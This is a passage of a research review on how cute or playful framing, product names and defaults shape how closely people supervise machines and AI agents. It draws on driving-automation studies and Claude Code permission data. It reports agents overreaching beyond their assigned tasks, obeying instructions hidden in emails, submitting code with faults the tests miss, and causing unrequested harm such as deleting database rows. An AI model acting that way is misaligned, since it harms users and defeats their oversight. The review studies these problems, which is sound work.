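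Participants blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash, whereas managers at some companies held the AI more responsible for mistakes when it was called an "employee". The two results are compatible because the other driver clearly caused the crash, while whoever drafted the managers' documents made the errors in them. Waytz and colleagues did not test a crash that Iris caused, so their experiment is a poor guide to whom users would blame if a named agent deleted the wrong emails.

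Cuteness seems to make people more forgiving when a machine fails. In seven laboratory experiments on AI assistants in tourism and hospitality, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021, *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?*) found that customers were more tolerant of a failure when the assistant had a cute appearance, voice or way of speaking. This was partly because customers felt tenderness and partly because of how well they expected the assistant to perform. The effect also depended on how serious the failure was and whether the customer was short of time, so people who forgive a mistaken restaurant booking may not forgive an agent that loses their mailbox.

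The customer's relationship with the company can matter too. In *Customers' Response to Robots of Different Appearances*, JaKyung Lee compared cute and "cool" robots in four experiments using written scenarios. Cute robots left customers more satisfied and more willing to return when the relationship was communal, meaning that the two sides look after each other without tracking what each owes. "Raising" an agent suggests a communal relationship, although an owner who receives a large token bill could quickly start to see the agent as a purchase too.

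Forgiving an agent's small early errors can weaken supervision, because the user discounts low-stakes evidence of how reliable the agent is. A user who laughs off three misfiled messages may connect a bank account that they would otherwise have withheld. Lv and colleagues studied how people reacted to failures. They did not study whether a cute assistant made failures harder to spot, which is a separate question.

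*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) came closer to testing how people check a machine's work. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. The robot's screen showed either a cute face with large eyes or a plainer one. Participants saw two successes and two failures for each robot, and pressed one key to praise and another to criticise.

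The cute robot received 2.65 times as much praise as criticism on average, and the plain one 1.71 times as much. The difference was not significant (p = 0.061), even on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction and is easier to pass than a two-sided test. Some participants found the plain face "unsettling", so the difference may reflect dislike of the plain face rather than the appeal of the cute one.

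If the effect is real, it would matter for any agent that learns from its user's feedback, because praise for bad work teaches the agent to repeat it. But people also overpraise machines that don't have a cute face. Eggers and colleagues cite a study by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to a program that played Tetris terribly.

### Confessing to a cartoon devil

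A frivolous design can lead people to reveal more about themselves, even when they can see that it is less secure. In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) asked 200 students at Carnegie Mellon University 15 intrusive questions about sex, drugs and dishonesty. One group saw a page titled "How BAD Are U???" in red letters, beside a cartoon devil. Another saw the university's crest and the title "Carnegie Mellon University Executive Council Survey on Ethical Behaviors". A third saw a neutral page.

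On average, students said yes to 28% of the questions on the devil page, 21% on the neutral page and 17% on the official one. For example, 45% of those who saw the devil page admitted trying to peek at someone else's email, compared with 29% of those who saw the official page. Yet a separate group of students who saw both designs rated the devil page much less secure. Students who answered on the devil page said they had worried less about privacy.

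John and colleagues could not check whether the confessions were true, so the students may have been making things up to suit the mood. However, students on the devil page were no more likely to say they had been tempted to confess to things they hadn't done. In a further experiment, students who saw the devil did not think the behaviours were any "cooler", but they found the questions slightly less intrusive. The devil page again drew more admissions to intrusive questions (33% against 26%) and made no difference to harmless ones. This is fairly good evidence that play makes people feel less is at stake.

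The design had less influence on whether people gave their contact details, which is closer to handing over an account than confessing is. At the end of the first of these surveys, students could leave an email address, which would link them to their answers. About 38% did so on both the devil page and the official page. Oddly, only 19% did so on the neutral page. In the later experiments, the design made no significant difference to who left an address.

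A short reminder about fraud removed the effect of the frivolous page. In a final experiment with more than 600 people, half first sorted emails into ordinary spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords and other secrets). The other half sorted pictures of fish by whether the species was endangered. People who sorted fish admitted to 33% of the behaviours on the frivolous page and 29% on the official one. Among those who sorted emails, the rates on the two pages did not differ.

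A similar reminder just before an agent asks for access might offset a playful design. The Chinese government's warnings about lobsters were less well timed, because most people would have seen them in the news rather than on the permissions screen. John and colleagues caution that thinking about privacy doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions about what to disclose, since some are already too guarded.

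### Cookies at the door

In 2016, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues at Harvard tested whether people would let a robot into a secured building (*Piggybacking Robots*, 2017). They placed a small wheeled robot outside two student residences whose doors opened only with a swipe card. Signs at every entrance told residents not to let strangers follow them in. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which carried a camera and asked passers-by, "Would you let me in?" In some encounters it also carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. For comparison, the plain robot sometimes waited inside and asked to be let out.

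| Robot | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped | Average stated trust, people on their own (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 1.80 |
| Plain, asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 | 3.10 |
| Cookie delivery, asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 | 3.06 |

The cookie disguise raised the share of lone passers-by who let the robot in from 19% to 76%, while their stated trust stayed almost the same. A survey of trust alone would have missed this effect. However, the researchers asked about trust in autonomous systems in general, and people may have trusted this particular robot more. Across the encounters, people who reported more trust were more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38), but stated trust did not explain why the disguise worked.

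The disguise probably worked because it gave the robot a reason to be there. People who met the plain robot at the entrance often said that they couldn't tell what it was for, and nobody who met the cookie robot gave that as a reason for their decision. The cookie robot differed in its branding, its cargo and what it said, and Booth and colleagues did not set out to make it cuter. The experiment is therefore evidence that people let a machine in when it appears to have a legitimate purpose, but it provides little evidence about the effect of charm. It was also small, and nearly all the participants were students or otherwise connected with the university.

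Groups usually let the robot in whether or not it had cookies. People chose whether to arrive alone or with friends, so groups may have differed from lone passers-by in other ways, but Booth and colleagues suggest that company reassured them. Company may also have reassured people in the queue outside Tencent. One person said she had let the delivery robot in only to share the video on Snapchat, and a viral craze gives many people that motive.

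In 15 of the 72 encounters, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they still helped it enter. Some raised the possibility only when an interviewer asked about their concerns afterwards, so they may not have been thinking about it at the door. Harvard's engineering school reports that only one person stopped to consider whether the robot was authorised to enter.

### When the pet holds the passwords

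Of the designs here, only the cookie robot changed what people let a machine enter. The plain robot had no obvious reason to be in the building, so a box of cookies made a big difference. But an agent on a user's computer already has a purpose, because the user installed it to do something. By analogy with the cookies, "Let me clear your inbox" might get more access than "Allow access to your mail", with or without a cartoon lobster beside it.

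Design may also have less room to increase approval with AI agents. Only 19% of lone passers-by let the plain robot in, but Claude Code users already approve nearly all permission prompts, so a cute face can't raise their approval rate by much. It could still affect how carefully users read the prompts, or which accounts they connect.

The frivolous survey is closer to that first choice of accounts, since it changed what people were willing to reveal. But the students decided about each fact separately, while someone who connects a mailbox hands over everything in it at once, including other people's messages and the means to reset the passwords of other accounts. The devil page also affected answers only to questions that people recognised as intrusive. "Read and write files" doesn't sound intrusive, so many users might agree to it however serious the page looked.

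The experiments on faces and chatbots measured attitudes and small bets, and not always the attitudes most relevant to unsupervised use. Barrow and Moore's participants judged whether a robot seemed honest, but whether to check an agent's work depends more on its competence. An agent that isn't trying to deceive its user can still give away a password because it misunderstood a request or obeyed an instruction that a stranger had hidden in an email. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, a friendlier manner did not change people's judgments of competence.

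The evidence is weakest on checking. The closest measures are the glances of drivers who hardly looked away and the key presses of 14 people watching a robot arm. All these encounters were also short. A design that charms someone for ten minutes could lead them to give an agent access to their accounts, which lasts until they remember to remove it.

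## Product names and supervision in automated driving

Tesla has sold a driver-assistance system called Autopilot for more than a decade, so driving offers the longest record of a consumer framing applied to a machine that people must supervise. A partly automated (Level 2) car steers to stay in its lane and controls its speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

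Researchers have studied drivers' first impressions of these systems and their behaviour over several weeks. The experiments on faces and voices were too short to measure behaviour over that period.

### What people infer from a name

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Each driver answered questions about two of five product names, picked at random. Interviewers did not mention the manufacturers or explain what the systems could do. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Autopilot also had the highest percentage for every other behaviour in the survey, such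 as texting or reading a book. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names.

Because the survey assigned names at random, it is good evidence that hearing "Autopilot" changed people's answers. But many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's system by 2018, so their answers may reflect its reputation as well as the name itself.

The survey also found a name that understated what its product could do. InsideEVs' *IIHS*, a news report on the results, puts the figure for Cadillac's Super Cruise at 27%. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead.

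In another survey, AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. AAA, a federation of motoring clubs, attributed this to the names. The figure alone can't show that, since people might expect the same of a system whose name doesn't suggest automation.

### One car, two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), a study for AAA's research foundation, tested whether such beliefs affect driving. Singer and Jenness put each of 90 people in the same Cadillac, which had Super Cruise, and covered its logos. Half the participants were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and half "DriveAssist", and they learned to use it from a booklet, a video or a demonstration drive.

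Both versions contained the same basic safety information, but the AutonoDrive materials emphasised what the system could do and the DriveAssist materials emphasised its limits. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat tone. The DriveAssist driver kept her hands on her lap near the wheel. Participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet Maryland freeway with a researcher beside them.

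After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to pay attention to the road. Even so, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would act to avoid a crash in all eight potential collisions the questionnaire described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using the system.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive | Statistically significant? |
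|---|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% | Yes |
| Knew after the drive that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% | Yes |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% | Yes |
| Time with both feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% | Yes |
| Share of the route with the system on | 92–93% | 92–93% | No |

The rows on hands and feet are a better measure of confidence than of poor supervision, because Super Cruise permits hands-free driving. Singer and Jenness did not report how long drivers looked away from the road. Their closest test of supervision came when the system handed back control without notice near the end of its mapped area. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. The main test used a four-second limit and found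 no significant difference. The handover was also a rough test of supervision, because the researcher often told slow drivers to take over.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the pictures, wording and tone changed with it. Afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading. That is possible, but the 42% who recognised the name as misleading may not be the same people who overestimated the system.

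A German simulator experiment that Singer and Jenness review gives more direct evidence on supervision. It used a more automated car, which drives itself under limited conditions and may ask the driver to take over. Participants first read material that either promoted or lowered trust in the car. Those who read the trust-promoting material spent more time looking away at another task and were less likely to step in when it was doubtful that the car was driving safely. In an emergency, they responded more slowly and were more likely to crash. So a description can weaken supervision, at least when it is much more detailed than a name.

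### What experience does

Watching the system work affected Singer and Jenness's drivers at least as much as the branding. People who had been on a demonstration drive kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had watched a video. They were also the least likely to take back the wheel within four seconds. Fu Sheng's livestream was a demonstration of this kind.

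An uneventful drive also made people overconfident, whichever name they had learned. Before driving, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly expected the car to slow down by itself if its set speed was too high for a tight curve. Afterwards, 62% did. Most drivers never encountered a situation that would have shown them they were wrong. In an earlier study that Singer and Jenness describe, 15 people drove the same route ten times with adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and following distance. They tended to forget the limitations they had learned about but never encountered.

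The effect of the branding shrank during the drive. In the first of the four two-minute stretches that Singer and Jenness analysed, AutonoDrive drivers had their hands away from the wheel 81% of the time and DriveAssist drivers 61%, a gap of 20 points. The gap over all four stretches was 11 points, so it must have averaged about 8 in the last three. Both groups relaxed as they drove, the DriveAssist group more so. The effect on beliefs about collisions also shrank, as the DriveAssist group grew more confident and the AutonoDrive group did not become detectably warier.

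Drivers can become less attentive as they get used to a system. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. At first, the volunteers were about as attentive with it as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. The system's name can't explain this increase because it stayed the same throughout.

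Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, then compared three groups totalling 29 drivers. Two groups became more distracted in the second fortnight. The third was distracted from the beginning, for more than 30% of the time it used Pilot Assist. Trainers had stressed the system's benefits to this group and demonstrated it, whereas they had briefed the other two mainly on where it works and what its limits are. This difference in framing could explain the third group's early distraction, but so could its newer software or the new recruitment rules, which were meant to find people who drove a lot on highways.

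Drivers also learn how little supervision a system requires. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 first-time Autopilot users who drove a Tesla for a month. When the car did not detect hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then escalated to alarms. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time to prevent an escalation, but they spent more of the period around each reminder looking away, doing other things or driving with no hands. The fall in escalations therefore did not mean that they had become more attentive. Users of AI agents may learn to dismiss permission prompts in a similar way.

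The design of the controls also affects supervision. Some systems switch off when the driver tries to steer, while others let the driver share the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations. An AI agent that abandons a task whenever its user interrupts might also discourage interruptions.

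### California against "Autopilot"

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016, according to a company filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). In November 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising, citing the names and Tesla's website promise of trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and that the US Constitution protected its right to use them.

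An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla. Electrek's *tesla avoids 30 day california sales suspension after dropping misleading autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling that the names followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through deliberate ambiguity. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the DMV had put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and given Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

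By then Tesla had changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Electrek reports that Tesla ended Autopilot as a product in the United States in January 2026. On 17 February, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

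In February, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order, Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Tesla argues that the DMV produced no evidence that any consumer was actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings to supervise them, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

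Singer and Jenness's experiment supports part of that argument. Nearly all their participants understood the instruction to pay attention, even when the system had the more flattering name. But the same participants overestimated the range of dangers the car would handle, and a driver who believes the car will brake for a deer has less reason to watch for one. Drivers can therefore learn from a warning that they must pay attention and still be wrong about when they need to.

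In a separate case, buyers in California are suing Tesla over its claim that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the advertising was false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Researchers studying the lobster craze would face the same problem, since nobody recorded which descriptions of OpenClaw each user had seen before installing it.

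Tesla recently began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where it is still seeking approval in several countries. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that the American website still says "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla is thus selling similar technology under a boastful name in the United States and a modest one in Europe, but comparing the two groups of drivers would be a poor test of the names' effect because the version that Dutch regulators approved in April is more restrictive than the American one.

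### From the driver's seat to the lobster

The names in these studies, such as "Autopilot" and "AutonoDrive", suggest that the machine can do the job, and the evidence indicates that they work by raising people's estimates of what it can do. "Lobster" and "puppy" don't suggest competence. If anything, they should lower the estimate, as the "toddler" label probably did for Khadpe and colleagues' chat assistant. The driving research is therefore a better guide to agents sold as "digital employees", or to a setting called "auto", than to agents that people raise as pets.

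A playful name can still acquire a reputation for competence. By March 2026, "lobster" in China also meant the AI agent that had run Fu Sheng's office while he was sick in bed. Someone who heard the word then might have expected a lot from the agent, much as Americans who answered questions about "Autopilot" in 2018 may have been thinking of Tesla.

Driving studies also provide little evidence about how much access users give an agent. The manufacturer decides what the car can control, and the driver decides only when to switch the system on. Singer and Jenness found no effect of branding on that choice, though they had asked all participants to use the system as much as they felt comfortable with. No driving study tests a choice like giving an agent access to a mailbox.

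The driver of a partly automated car could die in a crash, which is a strong reason to pay attention, and the car monitors whether they seem to be doing so. An agent's user is often elsewhere and, unlike a driver after a collision, may be able to undo some mistakes. But the agent may not detect that the user never checks its work. When the new Tesla drivers ignored every warning, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop and locked them out for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them to the same person. OpenClaw's full mode runs each command without checking whether anyone is watching.

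## How closely people supervise: permission logs and planted-danger tests

To tell whether "raising a lobster" makes people careless, researchers need to know how carefully people supervise an agent with a more businesslike image. The best records come from Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to programmers as a work tool. Its framing isn't quite neutral, because Claude is a human first name, but nobody asks users to feed or raise it. Claude Code users allowed the agent to do a great deal, and so did participants in three experiments with similarly plain agents.

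### Why auto-approval and interruptions can rise together

In Anthropic's records, experienced users of Claude Code turn on full auto-approve about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more (on about 9% of turns, compared with 5%). Both can be true because people who approve each command can simply refuse one, so they rarely need to interrupt. With auto-approve on, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent while it works.

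Suppose a user gives the agent 100 turns of work, each with ten commands that would need approval. With approval prompts on, the user can refuse any of the 1,000 commands before it runs, and interrupts the agent five times. With prompts off, the user interrupts nine times but can no longer refuse commands in advance, and so has to notice a problem in time to stop it. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which often leaves little time for that.

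The increases in auto-approval and interruptions may come from different people. Each figure is an average over everyone with a given amount of experience, so some experienced users may switch the prompts off while others do most of the interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Part of the rise in auto-approval may also come from people changing the old default to suit their preferences.

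It can be reasonable for people to trust an agent more and step in less as it improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

But supervision also decreases on complicated work, where errors are harder to spot. Anthropic estimates that, in the agents customers build on its models, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude judged whether a human was involved and sometimes saw one where there was none. Claude Code partly compensates for the drop in supervision by asking more questions as tasks get harder. It is impossible to tell from any of these records whether a user who didn't step in was reading along or was away.

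### Approved commands and rejected plans

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code dates from August 2026. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a rate of 93% and warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The same product's users reject plans for whole tasks much more often than permission prompts, turning down 39% of them according to Anthropic. A plan describes the agent's proposed actions in ordinary language, and the user usually knows what they wanted. A permission prompt shows one command, which may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

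Rejecting a plan is also less drastic than it sounds. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the option in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell the agent what to change. Many of the 39% probably wanted a different design and had not spotted a danger. Even so, the figure shows that people will push back when they understand what they are looking at.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. The rate also leaves out commands that run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off, and 62% of users had used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" on a command at least once. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written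 a standing rule to allow certain commands. Many of these rules allow, for instance, anything run through the programming language Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible way to ration attention if they really do it. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

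*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the permission prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (some reports had both problems). Users who turned the prompts off knew it was risky, but would otherwise have faced hundreds per session. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often either problem leads to one.

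People treated permission requests this way long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 that found few phone users read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and that people habitually accepted consent notices that looked like familiar boilerplate.

### One dangerous command

In a planted-danger test, researchers slip a harmful request or an error into routine work and see whether the person catches it. This avoids the problem with approval rates because the researchers know in advance what a careful supervisor should refuse.

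Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would have run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

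Repetition therefore seems to matter a lot, but it can't be the main reason the testers did so badly, because they missed five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster.

Anthropic published this test to justify making its automated check the default, so a poor human score helped its case. The check had blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files or customers at risk, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a programmer at work would. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The 13.6% figure probably better reflects how people treat prompts when little is at stake than how they protect their own projects.

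Some harm gets past approval in real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, and so had a chance to refuse them, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% where the automated check was on. This is a poor comparison of the two modes, because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are unusual.

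### People who write their own rules

Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, while the lobster craze brought in many people who had never used a command line. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and evening paperwork. The instructions compared the job to "supervising a new assistant", an ordinary workplace framing.

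The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked. For instance, the agent tried to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, and to permanently delete an old timesheet.

Participants used one of three permission designs. Some approved or refused every action. Others had an AI reviewer that let eight actions through and passed ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The rest began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

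| Permission design | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the agent asked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 60% | 40% | 18 |
| AI reviewer passes on doubtful actions | 54% | 46% | 10 |
| User writes rules first | 40% | 67% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least, about 20 percentage points less than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between them and the AI-reviewer group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

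Part of the explanation is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to make those decisions during the day. They chose "never" for only 16. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two kinds of snooping and no useful action, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

But the agent also asked for approval in the first design, so "ask" rules alone can't explain why the rule-writers did worse. Their whole shortfall came from approving more often when asked. The agent asked them about 199 overreach actions and they approved 133. At the 40% approval rate of the people who decided on every action, they would have approved about 80. Adding the 15 that ran under "allow" rules gives 95 out of 245, so they would have blocked 61%, slightly more than the first group.

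It is unclear why they approved more. People who objected strongly to a kind of action could rule it out with "never", so those who still got prompts may have been the more lenient ones. That could inflate the 67%, but not the overall gap, because the 40% in the table counts everyone in the group, including those who chose "never". Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, and they then took a prompt as proof that the system was obeying them. Yan had no way to test this.

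People also approved kinds of actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer answered "never" but then wrote an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those they approved the action when it came up. They may have had good reasons to change their minds. But rule-writers felt as much in control as the other groups did, which suggests that feeling in control of an agent is poor evidence of being in control of it.

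The rule-writers' result doesn't seem to come from how Yan recruited them. Yan assigned some later recruits only to that group, but among people who joined before then, the gap with the first group was still 25 points. The larger worry is that some approvals counted as mistakes may not have been. One of the seven overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 approved it. Excluding the call lowers the share of overreach those 34 people approved from 40% to 32%. The study also involved no real money or messages.

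These amateurs blocked far more than Anthropic's professional testers, but their job was easier. They read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages" and only had to decide. Seven of the 18 actions they saw were doubtful, so they had good reason to expect more, while each tester saw one bad command among many ordinary ones. The comparison suggests that the form of the request and the rarity of danger may matter more than technical skill.

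### Checks that could not find the fault

Users can also supervise an agent by checking its finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases.

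In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking of the code beyond the compulsory tests, but much of it could not have helped.

| What participants did | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

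(Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, one of them by reading the code directly.)

One task was to add up a club member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In a log, all of these checks would look like supervision.

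When participants missed the hidden fault and rated their confidence, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. In the second half they fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%, but their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. They did not check more often, but they chose better checks and understood the results better.

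Experienced programmers found more faults than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The extra interruptions by veteran Claude Code users may therefore reflect their programming skill more than anything they learned from using agents.

A visible failure made people more watchful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task the agent had obviously failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involve only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

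### Repetition, effort and defaults

People missed much of what went wrong even though none of these agents was presented as a pet. Managers checking drafts from a plainly described AI tool also found well under half of the planted errors. So if a researcher finds that people whose agents are presented as lobsters approve nearly everything, that framing is only one possible explanation, and probably not the first to consider.

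Repetition also affects how closely people supervise. A tester who caught fewer planted dangers after 50 prompts was using the same product, under the same name, as at the start. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, so anyone who leaves the prompts on can reach 50 quickly. Someone who uses an agent every day will also see more prompts than someone who tried it once. If the daily user reads them less carefully, the reason may be the number of prompts rather than fondness for the agent.

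How closely people supervise also depends on the effort it takes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who fixed a hidden fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time went on the repair. Someone who delegates a chore to save ten minutes won't want to spend that long checking it, whatever the agent is called.

People may not save their effort for risky tasks, either. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students managed posts and user accounts on a website, 50 of them with an AI assistant available. The study found no sign that students avoided handing deletions to the assistant, even though deletions are hard to undo. However, the students had little to lose, since the site existed only for the study. About half of the variation in how much people used the assistant came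 from differences between individuals, and stable personal habits like these could easily hide a modest effect of a nickname.

Defaults may now be the strongest rival explanation. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, began as the default on some Claude Code plans and was due to reach most Claude apps in late October. In current versions of Claude Code, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions. Users can switch back to manual approval, but the product then steers them toward auto mode. The prompt to approve a command includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

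Users therefore have less and less say in whether agents act without asking. A comparison of Claude Code's records from July and September 2026 could show a sharp drop in manual approvals even if no user had come to trust the agent more. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, an AI reviewer that users may have little or no power to adjust.

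People catch about 5% of dangerous commands after a long session, so a playful name that halved their attention would only lower that rate to 2.5%. The name could raise the rate by more than that if thinking of the agent as a clumsy animal makes people read more carefully.

An agent's name could matter more for which accounts people connect than for whether they see permission prompts, because a default setting can turn off the prompts but someone still has to connect each account. Many people also start out reluctant to do so. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

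## What users say about delegating to agents

People can easily refuse an agent access to email in a questionnaire, because they have no real inbox for it to clear. Researchers have also studied what people say about agents they have used, in Reddit posts, interviews and ratings of set tasks. None of these studies tested a nickname or a pet-like image, and most did not cover how users picture the agent. The closest evidence comes from interviews with ten women who built AI companions, which show what people let an agent do once they are fond of it.

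### Posts about OpenClaw

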